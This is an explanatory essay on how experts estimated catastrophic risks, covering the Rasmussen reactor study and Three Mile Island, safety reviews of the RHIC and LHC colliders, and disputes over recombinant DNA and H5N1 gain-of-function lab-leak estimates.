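The arithmetic is correct in every row, yet the answer changes by a factor of more than 100. The danger is that the tree can leave something out, which is a form of argument error and can't be detected from the total. Failures that share a cause are especially easy to miss. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled the emergency cooling systems of one reactor, though operators kept the core covered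 by other means.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, uncertain by a factor of five either way. They expected most meltdowns to do limited harm outside the plant. The accompanying summary compared reactors with other hazards and concluded that 100 reactors were about as likely to cause an accident killing 1,000 people as a meteor was to kill that many. Supporters of nuclear power quoted this comparison widely.

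Critics in Congress pressed for an independent check, and the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included von Hippel, who had criticised the study, and an engineer from the electricity companies' research institute. In September 1978 they reported that they could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low, but that he had greatly understated the uncertainty. They faulted the study's treatment of human behaviour and of failures with a common cause, found parts of it almost impossible to follow, and called the summary a poor description of the work. But they thought fault trees were the best tool available for finding weak points, and that the NRC should use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

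On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out. The emergency pumps started as designed, but the operators were misled by their instruments into thinking the system had too much water. They turned the pumps down, and about half the core melted. The containment building stayed intact, and very little radiation escaped.

American commercial reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At Rasmussen's best estimate, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 per cent, and even at the top of his range it was about 10 per cent. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance would have been 33 per cent. The accident was therefore about 17 times as likely at the higher rate as at his best estimate, which is substantial evidence for the higher rate but not proof. American plants have since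 run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, but that record doesn't vindicate the 1975 figure, because the accident led to extensive changes in training and equipment.

The study was better at identifying the main sources of danger. It had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had dominated the 1972 hearings, but regulators had mostly kept concentrating on the large breaks. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators cut back the emergency cooling, as later happened at Three Mile Island, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, then urged the company to send operators clearer instructions. It had not done so when Three Mile Island melted down thirteen months later. In 1988 the NRC asked the owners of every American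 nuclear plant to search their plants for weak points, and most used the method that Rasmussen's team had developed.

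## Particle colliders: physicists judging a risk to the Earth from their own experiment

In 1999, physicists had to judge whether a new experiment might destroy the Earth, without the kind of failure records that reactor engineers had for pumps and valves. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which accelerates gold nuclei to almost the speed of light and smashes them together. In a letter to *Scientific American*, a reader named Walter Wagner raised the fear that it might make black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another hypothetical product, the strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but his comments still set off a surge of questions from the press, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).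 Similar fears returned in 2008, when the European laboratory CERN was about to start a more powerful machine near Geneva, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

A strangelet is a lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets exist, last long enough and carry a negative charge, one that came to rest would attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. It might eventually turn the Earth into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

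Vacuum decay is a change in the state of empty space. Physicists think space can exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice, and a violent collision might shift it into a state with lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Gravity is normally far too weak for a collider to make a black hole, but it could be stronger at very short distances if space has extra dimensions. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it might settle inside the Earth and consume the planet.

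### Who wrote the reviews

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to review the dangers. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly ruled out all three. None of the four worked for Brookhaven, but all had research money from the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory. Busza also led one of the experiments that would use the collider.

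*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, written at CERN by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), reached the same conclusion about strangelets at RHIC. They had no direct stake in RHIC, but CERN was preparing to collide lead nuclei at the LHC. They acknowledged that their argument gave the LHC a safety margin about 50,000 times smaller than RHIC's.

CERN's director-general later appointed six scientists, one of them from CERN, to review the LHC's safety, and they reported in 2003. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that work, and four of its five authors worked at CERN. It was hard to find a reviewer anywhere in particle physics who had no stake in the outcome. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), nearly 9,000 physicists took part in CERN's experiments, and CERN said that half the world's particle physicists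 came there for their research.

### Nature's own collisions

The best-known safety argument is that similar collisions happen naturally and have not destroyed the Moon. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking it for about 5 billion years. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that iron nuclei have hit iron in the lunar soil about 2 × 10²² times at energies at least equivalent to RHIC's. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, a hundred billion times fewer.

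Dar and colleagues explained a weak point in the comparison with cosmic rays. In a collider, two beams meet head-on with equal momentum, so a collision can leave its products almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet is probably about as fragile as a nucleus, so one moving much faster than a tenth of the speed of light would probably break up before it could stop. If every strangelet made on the Moon moved that fast, the Moon could survive any number of them, while a slow strangelet from RHIC could come to rest in the surrounding equipment and start to grow.

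Dar, De Rújula and Heinz therefore looked at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would gather in the gas that forms stars, and a star containing one would end in something like a supernova. They calculated that a typical star would have a chance of about 10¹⁶ × p of containing one, where p is the chance that a single RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, and they would have noticed if strangelets increased that number by half. This puts p below 10⁻¹⁹. With 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

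This argument has a gap too. A strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second, but decayed before it could end up in a star, might be dangerous at RHIC and leave no trace in space. Jaffe and his co-authors acknowledged the gap in a revised version of their review. They thanked Wagner, whose letter had begun the controversy, and Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, for correspondence about it. Wagner had also suggested that positively charged strangelets could grow without limit, which the reviewers rejected because electrical repulsion would keep other nuclei away. It took specialists to distinguish the real gap in the evidence from the mistaken concern.

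Jaffe's team relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last long enough, those lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them. They thought each condition unlikely and compared the last to making an ice cube in a furnace. Data from an older Brookhaven accelerator suggested that every proton or neutron added to a clump multiplies its chance of forming by about 0.02. They estimated a further factor of 0.2 for every strange quark. A clump of two forms in roughly every collision, so a strangelet the size of a 20-particle nucleus, with 22 strange quarks, has a chance per collision of about

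0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

Over RHIC's lifetime this comes to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The estimate is reliable only if strangelets would form much as nuclei do.

The speed of the products doesn't matter for vacuum decay, because the new vacuum would spread from wherever it began. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. But our survival doesn't by itself show that such collisions are safe, because observers would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that RHIC had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in the safety case. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it with a model of when planets formed, since in a very dangerous universe most surviving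 observers would live on planets that formed early. They put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

### The changing case on black holes

Jaffe and his colleagues had what looked like an excellent bounding argument against black holes, of the kind used in LA-602 to rule out a burning atmosphere. They assumed that all the energy of a RHIC collision was concentrated in the smallest possible space, and found that gravity was still too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²². They called it "a pipe dream" to expect any accelerator to come close in the foreseeable future.

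Two years later, the physicist Steven Giddings suggested that the LHC might make a black hole every second if space has extra dimensions. The earlier calculation had used generous values for every quantity but assumed that space has three dimensions. Critics had also overlooked this assumption. Francesco Calogero, a physicist in Rome who objected to how his colleagues discussed strangelets, had thought that simple calculations settled the question of black holes.

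CERN's 2003 reviewers accepted that the LHC might make black holes, but said the black holes would evaporate and so posed no conceivable risk. Nobody has seen a black hole evaporate. In 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold wrote that whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation "remains an open question". When critics of the LHC cited this, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics would have to be really weird for black holes not to evaporate.

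CERN now needed a safety argument that would hold even if microscopic black holes did not decay. Giddings and Mangano (2008) provided one in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Cosmic rays should make black holes too, but a fast one with no electric charge could pass straight through the Earth, while a collider might make one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Giddings and Mangano turned to dead stars that are dense enough to stop the fast ones. A white dwarf packs about the mass of the Sun into a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. If black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would also destroy these stars quickly, but astronomers see white dwarfs and neutron stars that are much too old for that.

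Ord and colleagues describe the paper as three arguments, each covering for a failure of the one before:

- Several physical theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate.
- If they don't evaporate, they should keep their electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it has survived them.
- If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, they either grow so slowly that the Earth will reach its natural end first, or grow so fast that they would have destroyed stars that still exist.

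This is a much stronger case than the one from 2003, though it also came partly from inside CERN. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 safety review, worked there. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV*, later studied the same danger for a collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. That collider was still only a proposal, so physicists had much less to lose if it turned out to be dangerous.

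### Two in 100 million, times six billion people

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz called their limit of 2 in 100 million "safe and stringent". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the number of people alive:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

Kent thought politicians would clearly never have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing the expected number of people.

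The Brookhaven review used the survival of the Moon to set upper limits on the probability of a catastrophe. These ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions, and the weakest would allow up to 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version, the reviewers wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the phrase and wrote that they were not trying to decide what limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

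Dar and his colleagues also wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63 per cent.

Kent multiplied the limit on the risk by the world's population to test whether the limit alone was reassuring enough, as some of the reviewers had suggested. That is the right test for this question, though De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". It would be absurd as a prediction of 120 deaths, but Kent stressed that a limit is not an estimate, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. The multiplication doesn't affect the theoretical arguments, which Jaffe's team considered sufficient by themselves. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had said that the flaws he found left those arguments intact.

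Kent also asked how low the limit on risk should be. Under British policy on radioactive waste, the highest tolerable risk of an accident that might kill about five people was one in a million a year. Scaling that limit to the deaths of six billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and far less if future generations count. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had considered a more lenient limit, based on the chance of about one in a billion a year that an asteroid wipes out humanity. Kent replied that a natural danger doesn't entitle anyone to impose an avoidable one on other people. He wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He disagreed with some people at CERN even though CERN had helped to pay for his work.

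### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety review supplies P(X|A). Readers want P(X), and for that they also need to know how often such arguments fail and how dangerous the experiment would be if this one did.

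Suppose that a review puts the risk at one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a flawed argument leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the review's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the review's own number smaller would hardly help.

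One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the rate of flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing an error.

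The literature on collider risk also contains errors. Kent's paper overstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two, and he corrected it in 2015 after Johnson, a law professor, queried the figure. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* gives the 10⁻⁵ limit as one in ten thousand, when it is one in a hundred thousand. *Probing the Improbable* uses the lithium-7 account of Castle Bravo, which weapons scientists now think is wrong.

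None of these slips changes its author's conclusion, which points to the best reply to the formula: P(X|not A) may be tiny. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. How much this helps depends on the number:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall risk, when the review says one in a billion and 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
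| 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

Ord and his co-authors accept that nobody knows the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed (the left-hand column). For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that only 1 argument in 10,000 was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The assumption looks less bold once the disaster is broken into parts. Space would need extra dimensions of the right kind, and black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating. Someone who gave each of these three conditions a 1 in 10 chance, and treated them as independent, would already put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent. But 1,000 deaths is a generous allowance for a physics experiment.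 If the allowance were one death, the chance would have to be a thousand times smaller, and rough guesses like these could not establish that.

Independent arguments also help, for the same reason that Sandia's engineers gave warheads two safety switches. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unrelated flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 when both fail, mistakes add only one in a billion to the risk. The layers of argument in Giddings and Mangano's paper are therefore more reassuring than a single argument that gives a lower probability of disaster. But one cause can defeat several layers at once, just as it can defeat both switches. Kent pointed out that the limits drawn from the Moon and stars depend partly on the same theory as the arguments they are meant to support.

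*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the LHC would cause a disaster. Like Bethe's "simply impossible", that may be a fair description of the physics, but nobody can be that sure they made no mistake.

### How a court could judge the physicists

In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. CERN has legal immunity in Switzerland and France, and when Johnson wrote his article, no court had ruled on whether the machine was safe. He wanted to work out what a judge should do if a case like this ever required a ruling on that question.

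A court's usual methods fail in a case against a collider. Nearly every physicist who could testify either depends on colliders for a career or fears being killed by a black hole that one creates. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't solve the problem. If the loss of the Earth counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs every benefit, and the plaintiff always wins. If the loss counts as finite, someone has to estimate its probability. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, treated the loss as finite in a 2004 book and calculated that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

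Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and organisation behind the safety case, which they can do without mastering the physics. He lists four things to look for: defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity or neglect, and bias or outside influence. The history of the colliders offers evidence on each.

A judge assessing the theory would see that physicists had given three different arguments in nine years that black holes were safe, each with the same conviction in Johnson's view. To assess the quality of the work, the judge could consider the errors that Kent found in both RHIC reviews. Brookhaven also failed to replace the uncorrected version on its website, which might count as neglect.

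There is evidence of bias beyond who employed the reviewers. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine in Texas that would have been much larger than the LHC, after spending $2 billion on it. Many physicists lost their jobs, and Johnson thinks those who remained in the field learned to stand together against political threats. Mangano said that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". Calogero wrote that many colleagues, including friends, cared more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively.

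CERN's lawyers could interpret the same record more favourably. Scientists are supposed to replace an argument when someone finds a flaw in it, and each replacement was better than the last. The reviewers changed their text when Kent criticised it, and none of the corrections changed the conclusion. A judge would have to decide whether the conclusion stayed the same because it was true or because nobody involved was willing to give it up.

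A more basic limitation of Johnson's approach is that it leaves the physics undecided. His questions help a judge estimate P(not A), the chance that the safety argument is flawed. They help very little with P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because a laboratory's incentives have no effect on the charge of a strangelet. Any large laboratory would also look bad on some of these questions, so a judge who stopped every project that did badly would stop many safe ones. The approach makes more sense as a way to decide whether to demand another review before the machine starts. A judge can order a year's delay without claiming to know how black holes behave, and the delay costs far less than a cancellation.

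Calogero had already suggested that such a review use two teams. One team of experts would try to assess the risk objectively, while a red team tried to show that the experiment was dangerous. The teams would then criticise each other's work over several rounds. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg recommend the same arrangement as a way to reduce unconscious bias, and unlike a court it would test the physics directly. It is hard to find a red team that knows enough and has no reason to hold back. Particle physicists who argued convincingly that the experiment was dangerous might lose a collider they hoped to use. Astrophysicists might do better, since they study the dead stars on which the strongest safety argument depends and most of them don't need a collider.

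## Gene splicing, influenza and mirror life: biologists and lay panels as judges

Biologists have twice asked their own field to stop, over gene splicing in 1974 and mirror bacteria in 2024, whereas particle physicists defended their colliders. Between those two requests, biologists argued about experiments that made a dangerous influenza virus easier to transmit, and published two estimates of the risk that differ by a factor of about 40 million.

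### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he held off. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying kinds of experiment. Two of the signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique.

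About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should happen next. Berg chaired the organising committee, whose members included the biologists David Baltimore and Sydney Brenner, according to the National Research Council. The meeting recommended resuming most of the work, with stricter containment for more hazardous experiments, and postponing a few others.

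Sixteen journalists and four lawyers attended, but nearly everyone else was a scientist. The technicians who would handle the bacteria and the people who lived near the laboratories were not represented. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. Biologists therefore estimated the danger, decided how much of it was tolerable and decided to go ahead, with hardly any outsiders to question either decision.

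In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that paid for much of this research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines that set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest experiments to P4 for the most dangerous. Scientists still disagreed about the hazard. Two months earlier, *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (F.A.S. Public Interest Report, 1976) had sorted their opinions into three schools of thought.

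### Nine residents of Cambridge

Some of Harvard's own biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, objected to its plan to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city council held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. According to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards.

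Some people wanted the city manager to appoint supporters and opponents of the research, plus a few neutral citizens. He rejected this mixture because he expected it to create antagonism, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). He instead chose nine people who did no scientific research, though several worked in public health. The chairman ran a heating-oil business, and the other members included a structural engineer, a physician and a philosopher of science.

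The board met for about four months and questioned biologists from both sides. In November it held a kind of trial, in which the two sides also questioned each other. This let the members see which expert had an answer to the other's points, something Goldman thought a novice could use.

In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board took these conditions from other groups that had studied the research. The rules, which the council made law in February, required training for laboratory workers and put technicians' representatives on each institution's safety committee. This gave a say to one of the groups missing from Asilomar. The board also held that the value of knowledge cannot justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it.

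Wald and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, both praised the board's work. Its members had also learned enough to advise others. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three of them telling a new citizens' committee how it should monitor the research.

Cambridge is the standard example of laypeople handling a technical dispute well, but it proves less than people often claim. Both sides praised the board, which suggests that it was fair but not that it was right, and "yes, with conditions" is an easy verdict to praise. The danger also turned out to be small. By the late 1970s, specialists in infectious disease almost all agreed that the weakened strain of *E. coli* used in most of these experiments could not colonise a healthy gut, or become a pathogen from the addition of a little foreign DNA. By December 1977, NIH was considering looser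 guidelines. A board that understood nothing and copied the federal rules would have looked equally wise. Testing whether a lay panel can spot a real danger would require a case where the right answer was "no".

The board also had unusual advantages, none of which a panel of residents at Los Alamos in 1944 would have had. The research was public, and the federal government had already drafted detailed rules. Eminent scientists on both sides worked within a few miles of city hall and were willing to spend evenings explaining their views.

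### Two estimates of the same danger

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his laboratory had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, the mammals that influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 has killed around 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it doesn't pass easily from person to person. Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk* quotes Fouchier calling the altered virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He and other supporters said the research would help the world prepare for a pandemic.

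In October 2014, after several safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government paused new funding for research expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. That December, two specialists in epidemics who did not do such experiments published an estimate of the risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from reports to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). High-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory each year. Simple models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one worker infected with a transmissible influenza virus would start a global outbreak. Multiplying the two gives

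0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

or roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this work.

They then multiplied the world's population by the share of people infected in past influenza pandemics (24 to 38 per cent) and by a death rate of 1 to 60 per cent. The paper gives the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure must be a slip, since the inputs give about 17 million. The paper also uses the lower figure to calculate 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year, which would require 20 million.

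At a meeting that month, Fouchier said he preferred no numbers to "ridiculous numbers that make no sense". In January he published some of his own. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same CDC reports but counted people instead of laboratories. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate of viral infection below 1 in 70,000 for each person with access in a year. He then reduced it in three steps:

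- by a factor of 10 for the stricter containment at his laboratory
- by 65 per cent because his staff were vaccinated
- by another 80 per cent because anyone exposed would get antiviral drugs

This left 1 in 10 million per person per year, or one infection in a million years for a laboratory of ten people.

He treated the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on in the same way. Starting from the same 5 to 60 per cent, he divided by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, by another 100 because they would go into quarantine, and by 2 because the altered virus probably spreads less well in people. At the top of the resulting range, the chance of an infection that spreads is

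10 people × (1 in 10 million) × 0.00003 = 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year

which is once in 33 billion years. Fouchier called this negligible, given that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

His figure is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The gap breaks down as follows:

| What Fouchier changed | How much it lowers the risk | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counted 10 workers instead of an average laboratory of 34 | 3.4 times | CDC reports |
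| Counted only infections with viruses | 4 times | CDC reports |
| Stricter containment | 10 times | His assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 times | Studies of ordinary influenza vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 times | Studies of patients |
| Less virus shed by an infected worker | 100 times | His assumption, citing clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Number of people a worker would otherwise meet |
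| Virus less suited to people | 2 times | His assumption |

Different data explain very little of this, since both sides used the same reports, and the two ways of counting infections account for a factor of only about 14. Even that factor is doubtful. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) points out that a run of years without an accident doesn't mean the rate is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years this is 0.15 per cent, close to the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby had originally used.

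Most of the gap between the estimates comes from their methods. Lipsitch and Inglesby looked at how often similar laboratories had had accidents, while Fouchier listed one laboratory's precautions and multiplied their effects. His approach has the advantage of accounting for unusual care at a particular laboratory, which an average over many laboratories would miss. Lipsitch and Inglesby had acknowledged that their figure might be too high for such places. But, as with the two safety switches in a warhead, multiplying is valid only if the precautions fail independently.

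Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If 5 per cent of infections go unnoticed, the two factors of 100 disappear for those infections, and the overall chance of spread rises about 500-fold, from once in 33 billion years to once in about 66 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby also objected that the CDC infection rate already included many vaccinated and treated workers, so Fouchier had counted those protections twice. They added that clinical data suggested vaccination and drugs together would make an infected person 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100. Finally, they cited three accidents at the CDC in 2014 in which staff carried dangerous material out of the containment laboratory, believing it was harmless, to places where the laboratory's precautions could not help.

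The formula for argument error, which Ord and his colleagues applied to colliders, undermines an estimate this small even more. If Fouchier's reasoning has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is right in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

Fouchier's interest in the research may have affected his numbers. He declared that the European Union and NIH funded it and that he was an inventor on a related patent. All eight of his changes lowered the estimated risk, and he had discretion over several of the numbers. His description of the virus also became less alarming after he announced the result in 2011, when a frightening virus made the work look important. By 2015, the danger had become a reason to stop the work, and he argued that his virus was adapted to ferrets and unlikely to spread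 as easily in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this argument lowered the benefit as well as the risk, because the experiments help predict pandemics only if ferrets are a good guide to people.

None of this proves that his interest produced the number. Someone with no stake who trusted the laboratory's precautions might have multiplied the same factors. Lipsitch wasn't neutral either. He had no experiments of this kind to protect, but the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported in January 2015 that he wanted the research stopped altogether. His estimate is more believable mainly because it relies on fewer guesses, and because he and Inglesby listed reasons why it might be too high or too low.

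### The commissioned analysis

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted people without a personal stake to direct a full risk assessment. In March 2015 NIH gave a $1.1 million contract to Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Gryphon did none of the experiments, but NIH, its client, paid for them, and Gryphon depended on the researchers doing them for facts. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, explained that his team interviewed only researchers about details such as how often laboratories do certain experiments, because nobody else knew.

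Gryphon used fault trees, the method from the reactor studies, to trace how accidents could infect someone, and other models to follow any outbreak that resulted. It mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones. Some alterations could produce an influenza virus with a greater risk of causing a pandemic than any known natural strain, but most would not. Gryphon also found that a thief who secretly infected a member of the public would be much more likely to start an outbreak than an infected worker would, because employers monitor and isolate their staff. One such theft every 50 to 200 years would add as much risk as all the accidents, so Gryphon thought security deserved as much attention as safety.

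NIH had also asked for the absolute risk, which Gryphon was reluctant to estimate. In its December 2015 draft, Gryphon said it knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over twenty years. It estimated that if three had gone unnoticed, those laboratories together might cause a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Klotz (2015), a biochemist at an arms control organisation who opposes nearly all such research, quoted these figures in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* and found it hard to believe that there had been no infections. Klotz also used Gryphon's numbers to estimate the risk for altered bird flu in a stricter laboratory.

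| Estimate | Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | Chance that it spreads widely | Combined, per laboratory-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% | 5–60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Gryphon's draft, for seasonal influenza, if three infections went unnoticed | 0.15% | 0.4% | About 1 in 170,000 |
| Klotz, for altered bird flu | 0.0045% | 0.4% | About 1 in 5.6 million |
| Fouchier, for his own laboratory | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.003% | Below 1 in 33 billion |

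Gryphon's assumed infection rate is close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but they disagree about what follows an infection. Gryphon gave an infected worker only a 2 per cent chance of starting a local outbreak, and a local outbreak a 20 per cent chance of becoming a pandemic. Klotz estimated a far lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby did, yet he still wanted a ban. At 90 million deaths per pandemic, a 1 in 5.6 million annual chance of a pandemic means about 16 expected deaths per laboratory per year, and he argued that no ethics board would approve an experiment expected to kill that many people. Kent had used the same reasoning about the collider at Brookhaven.

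Fouchier instead compared the risk with that of a natural pandemic. He argued that natural influenza pandemics had arrived about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is probably true even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, as long as few laboratories do the work. But it is a reason to do the experiments only if they make natural pandemics less likely or less deadly, which was also disputed.

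Gryphon's final report, published in 2016, estimated that an accidental infection would occur in American influenza and coronavirus laboratories every 3 to 8.5 years, with a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. These figures imply a pandemic about every 750 to 2,100 years. Casagrande later told Undark that the report included a short passage on absolute risk because it had to, and used it to explain why such figures were a bad idea. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies risk and advised on the process, thought the team was conscientious but called the report "essentially unauditable". It was more than 1,000 pages long, and Casagrande came to agree that it was too complex.

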